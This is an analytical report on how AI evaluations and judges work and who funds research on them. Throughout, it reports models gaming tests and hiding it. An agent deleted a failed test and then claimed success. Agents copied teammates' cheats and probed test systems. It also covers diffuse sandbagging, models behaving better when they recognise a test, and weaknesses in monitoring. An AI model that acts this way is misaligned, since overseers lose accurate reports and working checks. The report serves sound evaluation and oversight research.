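A model's cheating rate varies across settings. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and checked every run for cheating. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so more than a third of the passes came from cheating. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all five models it tested on similar tasks, and that most of them didn't admit it when asked.

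Cheating can also spread between agents that work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes experiments with 20,111 agents, which were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before they could see anyone else's work, 33% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

These figures also depend on how well the evaluators detect cheating. UK AISI uses an AI monitor that may miss cases, so it treats its rates as lower bounds. NIST had people confirm each case that its tool flagged, which removes false alarms but doesn't find cases the tool missed. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) instead plants opportunities to cheat in its tasks, designed so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. As with planted errors, this method reliably counts the planted kind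 of cheating but may miss other kinds.

### Do models behave differently in tests?

A model that recognises a test could behave well during it and worse in real use. Remarks by Claude models in Anthropic's Petri scenarios are good evidence that models sometimes recognise tests.

It is harder to show that models behave differently because they recognise a test. The Petri results can't settle this, because the more realistic scenarios also made the opportunities to misbehave subtler. A cleaner experiment would keep the opportunity the same and change only the signs that the situation is a test.

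Records of real work avoid the problem. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2%. In one case, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported the conversion complete. The 2% rate can't be compared directly with Gray Swan's because the tasks and the behaviour counted are different, but it shows that agents also misrepresent success outside tests.

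### Which remedies work?

A *held-out evaluator* is a judge or set of test cases that plays no part in training. If the training score rises and the held-out score doesn't, the model is probably learning what its judge rewards rather than improving at the task. Wahi held out 19 of 100 contract cases, and scores rose 11.1 points on the training cases and 10.5 on the held-out cases. He considers these similar gains his best evidence of real improvement, but the held-out gain amounts to only two of the 19 cases.

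A held-out judge is less useful if it shares the training judge's faults, and it can have faults of its own. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out judges from different model families. Their scores correlated at 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended questions, where answers that scored higher with one judge tended to score lower with the other. A developer who keeps choosing the version with the best held-out score is slowly optimising against the held-out judge, and eventually needs a new judge.

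Fresh human audits, in which people label a random sample of the newly trained model's outputs, don't depend on a second judge. Labels from before training can't replace them, because those labels measure the judge's error rates on outputs that the model may no longer produce. In the worked example, the share of correct answers fell from 70% after one round to 47% after twenty, and 100 fresh labels at each point would nearly always reveal the drop. The developer could then go back to the earlier version. Wen's result is a reason to give auditors enough time, expertise and independent evidence to catch wrong answers that sound right.

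Machine checks can stop some bad changes before they do harm. Wahi's system rejects any change that fails a fixed rule, even if an AI reviewer approves it. Over about 50 rounds, the checks blocked or reversed 13 changes. Six of these had passed the AI reviewer and then lowered the measured pass rate, once from 88.9% to 33.3%. Wahi also plants cases that no honest agent can pass, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. An agent that cheated on only some of the cases could still escape notice.

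Models can also exploit machine checks, as the agents that cheated on visible tests did. The checks are safer if the agent can't see the tests, edit them or reach the answers. Telling agents not to cheat is a weaker safeguard. In Kouremetis's experiments, the strictest instructions reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more. Some of the remaining cheating moved from searching the web to probing the test system.

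Rejecting one agent's cheat isn't enough to stop other agents from cheating if they can still see it. Vaid found that 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat. Developers who run agents in teams should therefore remove rejected cheats from the shared record as well as denying them credit.

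## Who already pays for research on evaluation methods?

Evaluation funding pays for three kinds of work, and OpenAI's GDPval needed all of them. Building the benchmark meant writing 220 tasks, and running the evaluation means paying professionals to grade each new model's deliverables. The third kind is research on judging, which OpenAI did by comparing an experimental AI judge with the human graders. That comparison helps other evaluators decide how far to trust such a judge.

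AI companies, philanthropies and governments pay for all three, often under the same heading. The largest announced sum, at least $2 billion over five years, seems to be mainly for running evaluations. Only one programme's figures allow an estimate of spending on research on judging, and that estimate is a few million dollars.

### AI companies and vendors

In September 2026 Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models from inside the company. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will try to make models misbehave, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, or an average of at least $400 million a year between them. The money is for "building capacity", which could include developing new methods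 as well as hiring testers.

In 2024, Anthropic offered to pay other organisations to develop evaluations, but *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations* does not state a budget. Anthropic mostly asked for new tests, such as tens of thousands of science questions and tasks that would challenge graduate students, and tests of whether models can help with cyberattacks.

In one item of that call, Anthropic asked for large datasets for testing models as graders. Each dataset would contain questions, several answers to each question, a ground-truth score for each answer and the rubric behind the scores. Anthropic considered the lack of a varied enough test set the main obstacle to reliable AI graders. This is still a problem, since a grader's rank on one test is a poor guide to its rank on another.

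Companies that sell evaluations or data are mostly paid by others, but some also fund public work, as Gray Swan does with its cheating tracker. Some research grants cover the cost of buying human labels, so charitable money can also reach the companies that collect them.

### Philanthropies

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, ran two relevant funding calls that closed in April 2025. In *A Call for AI Safety Research*, it planned to spend about $40 million over five months, with more available if the applications were good enough. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million and could pay for anything from model access to a new research organisation.

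The call covered 21 research areas, most of which have little to do with judging outputs. One was about when models trick human raters into giving them undeserved scores. Another, on systems for controlling untrustworthy AI, included tests of oversight methods such as debate. Open Philanthropy marked the control area as a favourite, but not the one on tricking raters.

The other call, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals*, was about measuring what models can do. It covered harder benchmarks of dangerous abilities, better access for outside testers and a better science of evaluation, including research on how results can mislead. Ideally, the benchmark tasks would take world-class experts days to complete.

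An earlier call, in November 2023, had produced benchmarks including LAB-Bench, for biology research, and Cybench, for cybersecurity. The UK and US governments' AI institutes used these two to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. But benchmarks can lose their usefulness quickly. When the 2025 call opened, Claude 3.5 Sonnet already matched or beat people in two of LAB-Bench's five categories.

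Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, took applications for research on trustworthy AI until 17 May 2026. It offered two tiers of funding, one up to $1 million and the other from $1 million to more than $5 million, for projects lasting one to three years. Successful applicants could also get computing power and help from software engineers. These terms come from *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*, an AI-written summary of the call.

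Several of the research questions in Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) match problems from earlier sections:

- How can an evaluation stay valid when developers optimise models against it?
- Which oversight methods still work when evaluators make the same mistakes?
- Do AI judges have biases like those of people?
- When can a weaker supervisor train a stronger model, and when does this fail?

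Schmidt Sciences notes that most research on overseeing superhuman AI has been theoretical. It wants experiments that show when methods such as debate and unsupervised elicitation work or fail in practice.

### The UK government

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, whose research agenda deals with judging more directly than any of these calls. AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* asks for a set of debate questions on which a dishonest model could win with obfuscated arguments, so that researchers can test whether a new debate protocol prevents this. It also asks for benchmarks in which the judge can't see everything an agent did, to simulate the limits of human supervision.

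Another request is for a benchmark of how well AI systems judge research advice, which rarely has a single checkable answer. Researchers would have to show that scores don't simply rise with more computing power and more training on checkable tasks. Otherwise, a better score might reflect only a more capable model rather than better methods for judging advice. UK AISI knew of no earlier work on this.

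AISI also wants experiments on whether training works better when confident human raters count for more, when raters discuss an answer first, or when they spend longer on each answer and so produce fewer labels. Carro and colleagues tested confidence weighting and discussion in their debate experiments, but they didn't train a model on the verdicts. AISI also wants to know whether small changes to the input can change the outcome of an oversight method, another question on which it knew of no earlier work.

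AISI has also paid for new evaluations through a bounty programme, which Open Philanthropy lists among the institute's other funding in early 2025.

### How much goes to research on judging?

The table sorts what each programme asks for into the three kinds of work.

| Programme | Running evaluations | Building benchmarks | Research on judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Accenture | Tests of models and safeguards | Possibly | Possibly |
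| Anthropic's 2024 call | Trials of how much AI helps people | Tests of dangerous abilities, science questions | Graded answers for testing AI judges |
| Coefficient, safety research | – | Tests for interpretability methods | How models trick raters, tests of debate |
| Coefficient, capability evaluations | Access for outside testers | Tests of dangerous abilities | How results can mislead |
| Schmidt Sciences | – | Controlled settings for studying misbehaviour | Shared errors, judge bias, optimisation against evaluators |
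| UK AISI's Alignment Project | – | Benchmarks for oversight methods | Errors by human raters, tests of oversight methods with people |

Coefficient's call for safety research is the only one with both a total and a list of areas. If Coefficient had split the $40 million evenly among the 21 areas, each would have received about $1.9 million. The area on tricking raters and the one that included debate would have received $3.8 million together, though only part of the second is about judging. A reasonable estimate for research on judging is therefore $2 million to $4 million, but it could easily be wrong because a single large grant could be worth $5 million, and Coefficient may not have funded what it hoped to when it wrote the call.

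No similar estimate is possible for the other programmes. Two of the seven topics in Schmidt Sciences' agenda, the science of evaluation and the oversight of superhuman AI, are largely about judging. One of Schmidt Sciences' larger grants could match Coefficient's whole estimated share. Anthropic's 2024 call and AISI's research agenda don't list funding amounts by topic.

Anthropic and Accenture expect to invest $400 million a year, about 100 times the upper estimate for Coefficient's call, but this ratio is a poor guide to funding across the field. If a tenth of the $400 million went into developing better methods, it would come to $40 million a year, as much as Coefficient planned to spend on all 21 areas. The comparison also leaves out AI companies' own research on judges, whose cost is hard to estimate because the same staff may build a judge, train a model against it and test the result.

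### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators used to work under tighter restrictions. METR (2026) disclosed that it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a confidentiality agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published.

In September Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then made a similar promise. His promise followed the disclosure that OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

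Anthropic announced in October that it had started giving this access to a team from METR. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the team has six members and that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks.

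In November OpenAI followed with four groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to undermine their own alignment or their successors' (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

Transluce's six-week pilot with OpenAI, which starts in early December, is closer to research on judging. Transluce staff will review OpenAI's own alignment evaluations to find out how well they capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms, which are narrower than METR's terms at Anthropic.

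| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors | A handful of models, selected evaluations and records of past runs |
| What the company supplies | Laptops and office space | Computing, devices and temporary workspace |
| What the company may redact | Information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
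| What the evaluator may say about redactions | Whether they were justified | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

Neither evaluator needs the company's approval for its conclusions, and both can tell readers when a redaction matters, but readers still can't check the redacted evidence. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may be the most capable ones. Those findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the full report.

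Critics say that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the access falls short of the promise.

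Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs, while Anthropic pays Accenture directly. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic would prefer the money to come from a shared fund or a government, but that neither exists yet.

Accenture also uses Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, more than any other customer. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives Anthropic's criteria for independence, which include holding no equity in the developer and not depending on it financially or operationally. Accenture has many other clients, so it may not need Anthropic's fees. But its programmers rely on Claude Code, so it is harder to argue that Accenture is operationally independent of Anthropic.

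### Which methods have a commercial buyer?

AI companies already pay for methods that make their own products better or cheaper to develop. Examples include OpenAI's CriticGPT, Meta's judge trained on constructed preferences, and Google DeepMind's method for training models to correct themselves. A developer gets a better training signal from a better judge or checker, which it can keep private.

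Companies also have a reason to use statistical corrections, because these reduce the number of human labels they have to buy. They have less reason to pay for developing new corrections, since competitors can copy a published formula for free.

Some other work seems to have no obvious buyer:

- **Evidence about shared weaknesses.** Kohli's study of correlated errors is useful to everyone who relies on a panel of judges. A company that paid for such a study would share the benefit with its competitors, and might learn that its own published scores were unreliable.
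- **Public collections of expert verdicts.** A company that buys expert verdicts like those in EuroExec has a reason to keep them private, because other developers could train on them and a published test is easier to game.
- **Oversight of work that nobody can check yet.** Developers study debate, but no leading company is known to use it in production. Peer prediction without labels is even further from a product.

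This division isn't fixed. Companies sometimes pay for tools that everyone can use, as Anthropic did with Petri. Demand can also change as AI systems take on new work. Few companies may have wanted to pay for AISI's proposed benchmark for research advice when AI systems did little research, but a company that lets AI systems choose its experiments has a direct interest in knowing whether their advice is good.

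## Should research funders spend more on evaluation methods?

A method that no company will pay for is worth a grant only if it matters more than whatever else the money could buy. People who want more spending on evaluation methods mostly argue that AI systems will soon produce far more work than anyone can check, so checking will limit how much of it people can safely use.

### Cheap work and expensive checks

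Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, turn this argument into an economic model. They rank tasks by a number i, from 0 for the easiest to automate to 1 for the hardest, and give each task two costs:

cost to automate = i / K

cost to verify = w × t / S

K is computing power combined with reusable knowledge, w is the wage, t is the time until a mistake is discovered, and S is the checker's experience. For some errors that a compiler catches, t is a few milliseconds, but for a bad investment it may be years, and whoever approved the investment bears the risk in the meantime. Companies automate a task when a machine can do it for less than w. They can afford to check the result when checking costs less than a budget B, which tends to be higher where failures are expensive.

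Suppose w is 1, S is 0.8, B is 0.5 and t equals i, so the tasks that are hardest to automate are also the slowest to check.

| | Tasks worth automating | Tasks people can afford to check | Automated but unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| K is 0.5 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| K doubles to 1 | 100% | 40% | 60% |
| K is 1 and experience falls by a quarter | 100% | 30% | 70% |

Experience can fall because people gain it partly by doing routine work. If they learned only from such work and AI took over half of it, their experience would eventually halve. Catalini and colleagues call this the *missing junior loop*. As evidence, they cite a 16% relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI. This finding is about hiring, and we won't know for years whether the next generation of experts is worse at checking.

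The model also predicts that expert checking will concentrate in fields such as healthcare, finance and defence, where mistakes are costly to the company that makes them. Even there, companies will check only a sample of outputs. Developers can use records of the experts' corrections to automate more of the experts' work.

The case for public money is that a company that skips a check keeps the savings, while its customers and the public bear part of the harm when the work fails. If AI systems produce a million outputs, 60% go unchecked and 5% of those are faulty, then 30,000 faulty outputs go undetected. Catalini and colleagues want governments to make companies liable for such failures and to treat verification tools and ground truth as *public goods*, which one person can use without leaving less for others and which providers can't easily restrict to paying customers.

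### The model's weakest assumption

The gap widens because of the assumption that computing power makes tasks cheaper to do but not cheaper to check, so K appears only in the first formula. If doubling K also halved the cost of checking, people could afford to check 80% of tasks in the table's second row, leaving 20% unchecked.

Better tools can lower t or raise S in the model, but only as separate investments. Catalini and colleagues also count any check a machine can do, such as a unit test, as ordinary work rather than verification, so verification is scarce partly by definition.

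In the core model, using AI to check AI carries a penalty that makes AI systems drift faster from what people want. Catalini and colleagues assume, rather than derive, that this penalty is much larger than 1. Correlated errors are a real problem, since Kohli's nine judges were only about as useful as two independent ones, but two votes are still better than one. A large penalty is more plausible when developers use the judge's scores to train a model.

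In the model, the case for building up expertise also depends on wages. If the wage w is fixed, more experience always makes checking cheaper. But in one extension, pay rises faster than experience. If pay grew with experience to the power of 1.5, a check by an expert with twice the experience would cost 41% more. Training would then help only if it produced enough experts to bring their pay down.

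Catalini co-founded Lightspark, which builds payment systems on Bitcoin, so he has a commercial interest in the paper's recommendation to use cryptocurrency systems to record where an output came from. The paper's argument about the cost of checking doesn't depend on that recommendation.

### Who will judge AI's alignment research?

Another argument for spending more comes from alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. Developers hope that AI will do much of this research, but that helps only if someone can tell good research from bad. If reviewers approve a persuasive but mistaken result, a developer may train its next model with a method that doesn't work, and that model may then help with the next round of research. A faulty alignment method may seem to work until a model has a real opportunity to misbehave, whereas broken software often fails as soon as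 someone runs it.

A model could also deliberately do slightly worse research than it is capable of across many tasks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats this *diffuse sandbagging* as a separate threat, but one Anthropic expects to contain. Good scores on alignment tests offer limited reassurance because, as Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to game those tests. Cotra works for METR, which would benefit from more demand for evaluation.

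Some alignment research is easy enough to check. Researchers can hide a fault in a model and see whether a new method finds it, and the experiments in *TasteVal* had measurable results. The argument for spending more on evaluation methods is strongest for claims that nobody can test yet, such as the claim that a training method will still work on a much more capable model.

### What 53 experts recommended

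O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate areas of technical research on AI reliability and security, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025. The list had 105 areas, and the survey encouraged people to rate only those they knew. They marked their agreement with two statements from 1 to 5:

- **Importance:** solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
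- **Tractability:** an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

An area's score is its average importance multiplied by its average tractability. The table shows some of the areas closest to the subject, along with the two that scored highest.

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Score | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.3 | 3–4 |
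| Tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.2 | 3 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.7 | 9 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.5 | 7–8 |
| Evaluation methodology and metrics | 4.14 | 4.20 | 17.4 | 14–15 |
| Controlling untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.0 | 4 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.8 | 8 |
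| Iterated distillation and amplification | 4.00 | 3.22 | 12.9 | 9 |

The order at the top means little with so few ratings. If one of the three people who gave the leading area a 5 for importance had given it a 4, it would have dropped to third place. Evaluation methodology has a steadier score, with more ratings than most areas and the second-lowest variance. O'Brien and colleagues rank it 14th in their table but 12th in their text, probably because the table includes two areas that score below their cut-off of 4 for tractability.

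The survey supports funding evaluation methodology, but not putting it ahead of other technical work, since interpretability and control score about the same. It is also only indirect evidence about research on judging outputs, because its evaluation category covers metric design and the trade-off between safety and performance, among other things. O'Brien's team mainly invited people who had published in the listed areas, so many respondents probably rated their own fields, and some could benefit from the grants.

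The experts were less hopeful about two ambitious methods for supervising work that people can't check. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a model to report what it really knows. In iterated distillation and amplification, people use copies of a model to solve harder problems, then train a more capable model on the results. The experts considered both methods important but doubted how much $10 million could achieve. O'Brien and colleagues still list "scalable oversight tools" among their recommendations for grants below that amount. This recommendation fits the high score for monitoring agents better than the low tractability of these two methods.

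### Would companies pay anyway?

Many objections to evaluation funding are about tests of dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can help someone make a weapon, and not all of them apply to methods for judging outputs. But the objection that companies will pay anyway applies more strongly to these methods, because better methods also improve a company's products, which weapons tests usually don't.

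The economic model strengthens this objection. Catalini and colleagues predict large profits for companies that own trusted ground truth, and advise companies to treat verification as a competitive advantage. If they are right, companies will probably invest heavily in verification without help from funders.

But a company with such an advantage has a reason to keep its methods private. If it does, outsiders can't test them and each competitor has to pay to develop its own. Companies also have less reason to look for unwelcome results. O'Brien and colleagues note that a developer may want to understate a model's abilities in order to meet regulatory standards, which could make it reluctant to fund research on detecting hidden abilities.

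A funder should therefore ask whether a company would both produce the result and publish it. Companies often would not do both for collections of expert verdicts, which can be quite cheap. At the wage used in GDPval, the 4,000 hours of grading for EuroExec would cost about $190,000, although senior experts may charge much more.

### Would better evaluators speed up AI?

A good evaluator can also be used to train models, as DeepSeek's proof verifier was, so better evaluation methods could also make models more capable. One respondent in O'Brien's survey similarly worried that advances in dual-use AI capabilities could offset the safety benefits of predicting new abilities. This objection, too, applies more strongly to general-purpose judges than to tests of dangerous capabilities, because few developers would want their models to do better on those tests.

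One reply is that companies will build better judges anyway, so a grant would do little to speed up progress. That may be true, but then the grant also does little good, and a funder who gives this reply can't also claim that the project depends on the grant.

A better reply is that research on how far to trust a judge, such as a statistical correction, a study of correlated errors or an audit with planted mistakes, gives developers much less to train on than a new judge does. Better training signals can also make models safer, as when Kenton and colleagues used debate to reduce reward hacking. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too quickly could still reasonably oppose grants for general-purpose judges while supporting grants for finding the faults in such judges.

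### Do measurements matter without rules?

An evaluation may reveal a serious problem that nobody has to fix. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, isn't independent enough, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

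Anthropic also writes many of the rules it applies to itself. Its August 2026 report lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI research among the changes to its safety policy. An outside evaluator can argue that a model has crossed such a threshold, but Anthropic decides where the threshold is and how to respond when a model crosses it.

Cotra replies that good rules need evidence that doesn't exist yet. She considers AI companies' current safety claims too vague to verify or disprove, and thinks regulators can't enforce shared standards until researchers know how to measure the risk. She also wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that competitors can copy practices that work and outside scientists can check the evaluators' reasoning.

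There is some evidence that companies act without being forced to. Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic said they had slowed part of their models' training after a series of misalignment incidents. But they were responding to incidents, so this is weak evidence that a worrying test result would have the same effect.

The objection is strongest for measurements of catastrophic risk, where the people at risk usually have no say in the decision. It is weaker for everyday judging methods, since a hospital that learns its AI system makes too many errors, for example, can stop using it. A funder can reduce the problem by asking applicants who will use their results and which decision those results could change.

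### Could weak methods do harm?

People may take more risks if they trust an evaluation that doesn't work. Catalini and colleagues make this point about AI judges. In their model, using these judges raises the share of work that seems verified while AI systems drift further from what people want.

Models that recognise tests are a current example. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of the model's behaviour, and an AI judge scored how strongly recognising a test was connected to what the model did. The score was 6 or more out of 10 in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. According to cheema, Anthropic says little about whether this recognition improved or worsened the model's behaviour, or by how much.

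The effect could be large. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test and otherwise misbehaves 10% of the time. If it recognises 43% of the tests, an evaluator will measure a misbehaviour rate of 5.7%. If those are mainly the tests that would have provoked misbehaviour, the measured rate could be close to zero.

This objection applies equally to judging methods and to tests of dangerous capabilities, but it is mostly about using methods without knowing how often they fail. Research can measure the failures, as Ghafouri did by comparing faulty medical records with matching correct ones. But publishing the failure rate may not be enough. In Recchia's experiments, people became more confident in wrong AI answers even after researching them. A funder who pays for a new judging method should therefore also pay a separate team to look for its failures, and publish those results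 alongside the method.

### Do visible results attract too much money?

A benchmark gives a funder results it can show, such as a dataset and a ranking of well-known models. Research on why an alignment method works may produce nothing for years. Funders could end up supporting evaluation because its results are easy to see, even if other work would reduce more risk.

The expert survey has a similar bias. Its definition of tractability requires measurable progress within two years, which suits benchmarks and monitoring tools better than theory. O'Brien and colleagues also cite $25 million in Open Philanthropy grants as an example of funding for evaluation methodology, but the grants were for benchmarking AI agents on realistic tasks. Money labelled as funding for methods can therefore go mostly to new tests.

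Visible results help a funder see whether a grant worked, so they aren't a fault in themselves. The objection is also weaker for much of the research on judging, because a study of the errors that judges share attracts less attention than a new benchmark. If visibility distorts funding, that is a stronger reason to move money from building benchmarks to testing judges than to move it out of evaluation altogether.

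### Would the money do more elsewhere?

A funder could instead pay for alignment methods, policy work or public advocacy. The expert survey can't show which option is best, because it left out governance and policy, and its scores for evaluation, interpretability and control are too close to rank.

Advocacy could do more than research if the main obstacle is that governments don't act on the evidence they have. But Cotra expects that getting the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level will take shared technical standards, enforced across the industry and internationally. Such standards would require both political work and better measurement, and a shortage of either would make funding for the other less useful.

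The choice between funding alignment methods and funding evaluation is easier to analyse, because evaluation can help direct the spending on alignment. Suppose a funder has $20 million for one of two alignment methods. One would achieve two units of progress per dollar and the other would achieve one, but the funder doesn't know which is which. Choosing at random would achieve 1.5 units per dollar on average. A study that picked the better method 75% of the time would raise the average to 1.75, so the funder could spend up to about $2.9 million of the budget on the study before doing worse than choosing at random. If the study were right only 60% of the time, the limit would be $1.25 million.

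Even a funder who cares only about alignment methods should therefore be willing to pay to compare them. But in this example the better study justifies spending at most a seventh of the budget, and it isn't worth funding if the funder would choose the same method whatever it found.

### Better methods or better access?

Evaluators could also learn more if companies gave them more access. METR's access varied across its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, so comparing the reviews provides a rough test of whether methods or access limits evaluators more.

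*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing.

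The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the methods would detect a higher risk, which points to a problem with the methods. Access mattered too. The internal report included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

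METR had much more access for its next review, in November. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the risk from AI systems that automate AI research, and draws on extensive non-public data as well as the internal report. METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

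Greater access didn't make the evidence easy to interpret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about what it showed. Anthropic's researchers could presumably see whatever they needed, so limited access alone can't explain their uncertainty.

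Evaluation methods also limited earlier reviews. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had unredacted drafts and other internal material, and its main disagreement was about what Anthropic's evaluations could reveal. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but called several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It relied partly on the model having been in use for weeks without a major incident.

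In May, when METR (2026) first reviewed Anthropic's claims about automated research, it didn't think the report adequately supported its conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic's models had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all gave the same answer, up to 17% of their colleagues could disagree, at 95% confidence. A larger survey would reduce that uncertainty, but it would still only measure opinion.

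METR's own tests have the same problem. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR estimated the task length at which Claude Mythos Preview succeeds half the time to be at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR had limited time to test the model, but more time with it wouldn't have supplied the longer tasks that METR lacked.

Evaluators who already work inside a company therefore seem to be limited more by methods than by access, although these comparisons are imperfect because the models and questions also changed between reviews. Everyone else is probably limited more by access. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in November, to keep it from helping other AI developers, so readers can't judge how well METR interpreted it.

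Funders can do more to improve evaluation methods than to secure access. They can pay for longer tests, more experiments and more evaluators, but only a company or a law can grant access. Funders can at least prefer evaluators who have the right to publish their evidence, or the right to disclose what a company made them leave out.

### Where the two sides part

People who want to spend more usually expect the effort of producing work to keep falling faster than the effort of checking it. Mathematics is evidence against this, because AI can now translate some proofs within a day into Lean, which can check them automatically. Professional work supports the expectation so far, since reviewing a deliverable in GDPval took about a quarter as long as making one by hand, and a better model doesn't automatically shorten the review.

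The two sides also disagree about what companies would do without grants. Anthropic gave away Petri, but its redactions show that it may withhold the evidence outsiders most need, even when it has invited them in. A funder would most want to know how often companies develop a judging method and keep it private, and neither example shows this.

People also disagree about whether better evidence changes decisions. METR criticised the evidence for Anthropic's February report and then got far more data for its review of the August report, which suggests that criticism can at least improve access. But METR's criticism may not have been the reason, because Anthropic had also promised wider access in response to the year's incidents. It would be clearer that evidence changes decisions if a company delayed or restricted a model because of an evaluation, before any incident had occurred.

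Finally, some opponents accept that better judges would improve safety but think the harm from faster AI progress would outweigh that benefit. Evidence about judges can't settle this disagreement alone, because the answer also depends on how dangerous more capable models would be. Such evidence can still show which methods developers adopt as training signals and how much of the resulting improvement remains when independent experts check the work.
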